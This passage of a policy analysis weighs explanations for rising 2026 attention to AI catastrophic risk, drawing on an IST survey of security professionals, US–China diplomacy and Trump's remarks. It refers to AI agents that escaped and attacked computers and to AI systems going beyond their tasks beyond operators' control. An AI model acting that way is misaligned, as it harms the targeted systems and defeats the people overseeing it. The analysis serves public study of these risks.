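| Explanation | When attention should rise | Which danger should gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Events | After the July disclosures | AI agents that escape and attack computers |
| Rising capabilities | With each new model, before any accident | Cyber and biological misuse, then loss of control |
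| Company leaders' warnings | After their appeals, especially in September | Development too fast for anyone to control |
| Great-power competition | Around summits and disputes over chips | Misuse by a rival, AI in weapons |
| The field's strategies | Gradually, and first where it campaigned | Loss of control and extinction |

The survey closed just before the first disclosure, so the break-ins cannot have affected its results. They prompted the requests from Congress and the attorneys general, which followed within weeks and named the incident. Advocacy groups wrote to Congress and the White House almost at once to ask for an investigation. People had been similarly ready to make use of the comet that hit Jupiter and the anthrax letters. The break-ins had much less effect on the president, who called the danger a hoax about two months later.

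Rising AI capabilities fit the survey results better. IST opened the survey just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Project Glasswing, a related cybersecurity programme. Respondents' median forecast for human-level AI was 2032, and 52 percent of those who answered the cybersecurity section called AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws a critical risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French AI safety group CeSIA, offers some further support. It credits a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with opening a brief window of attention in 2026, even though crediting campaigners would have helped its case that the field should do much more advocacy.

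IST could test this explanation by comparing the answers it received before and after 9 June, when Anthropic launched the next version of Mythos in the middle of the survey period. The two groups would be small, and busy people may have answered later than enthusiasts, but the comparison would take almost no work.

The company leaders' appeals in September also came too late for the survey, although the heads of the same companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023. Their warnings seem to have made extinction something people can seriously ask a president about. In 2023 a reporter raised it at the White House as a joke. In the November interview, the columnist Ross Douthat reminded Trump that industry leaders themselves put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said and could be managed.

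Competition with China explains most of what the administration did. Officials competing with China would worry about what it might do with AI and resist anything that slowed their own side down. Both attitudes showed in the Pentagon's strategy, Trump's remarks, and the tighter chip limits the Commerce Department announced on 16 November. Competition can also produce limited cooperation, because neither side wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the survey, 54 percent of respondents thought AI would make escalation between the two countries more likely. But competition does not explain why so many of them also expected that people might lose control of AI,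 since that could happen in an American laboratory as easily as in a Chinese one.

The effect of the field's own efforts is the hardest to isolate, partly because the field funded the best evidence. The CeSIA essay counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That growth began long before the break-ins, as we would expect if the field's efforts caused it, but it also coincided with the release of more capable models. The essay's claim that the number doubled about every five and a half months does not match its own figures. At that rate, going from five members to 40 would take about 16 months, but more than three years had passed, so the growth was either slower or very uneven.

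If campaigning had been the main cause, extinction and loss of control should have gained more than other dangers. In the survey, however, misuse was well ahead, and most respondents thought extinction very unlikely. The same essay examined 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Other phrases can describe the same fear, so the count probably misses some submissions, but the gap is very wide. Campaigners may be partly responsible for it. The essay describes a joint letter from about ten organisations, most of which took catastrophic risk seriously, but which named no risk in the letter for fear that officials would stop reading.

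Domestic politics, which is missing from the usual list of explanations, best explains Trump's change of tone. The break-ins, the new models and the companies' warnings all came before he used the word "hoax", and he competed with China throughout. The most obvious change between September and November was that his party lost Congress. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reports that Democratic control from January could bring stricter oversight of AI. In the same interview, Trump said he would work with the Democrats on AI safety. If he accepts safeguards for this reason, he may not have changed his mind about the danger.

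Judging by these dates, new capabilities probably did the most to shape the views in the survey, the break-ins prompted the inquiries in Congress, and rivalry with China shaped the diplomacy. This is hard to test with the few dates available from a single year. IST could learn more by asking the same 111 people the same questions again. A large rise in concern about control, with little change in concern about misuse, would suggest that the break-ins had persuaded them.

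### Beyond misuse, and beyond AI

Security professionals in the survey worried about accidents and loss of control as well as enemy action. The 42 people who answered the nuclear weapons section most feared an accidental launch or escalation. They ranked faulty advice from an AI system, and officers trusting it too readily under time pressure, as the highest risks. In the cybersecurity section, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. People in the profession can discuss these forms of losing control without mentioning an AI system that tries to take over the world.

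Respondents also said that no institution had a procedure for acting on a warning that AI was escaping control. Shanahan and Reiner call this gap between judgement and action "the finding underneath all other findings". Because of this gap, private concern is a poor predictor of what governments will do.

Official statements had moved less far by late 2026. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry a warning about an escaped AI system, and Xi spoke of human control in general terms. But the G7 ministers' declaration on AI mentioned cyber-attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and left out loss of control, according to the CeSIA essay. In the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The ban has wide support (96 percent of respondents wanted a human to make the decision), but it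 deals with AI that a government has deliberately put in charge.

None of this suggests that the study of catastrophic risk as a class has become more acceptable. The survey covered biological and nuclear weapons only where AI might make them more dangerous, and it left out supervolcanoes, asteroids and natural pandemics. The September accord and both agreements with China concern AI alone. The 2022 Act does cover the dangers together, but it still has no dedicated funding. An official can now prepare for a summit on "super intelligence" as part of her job, but a proposal to compare it with a volcanic winter may still seem odd to her colleagues.
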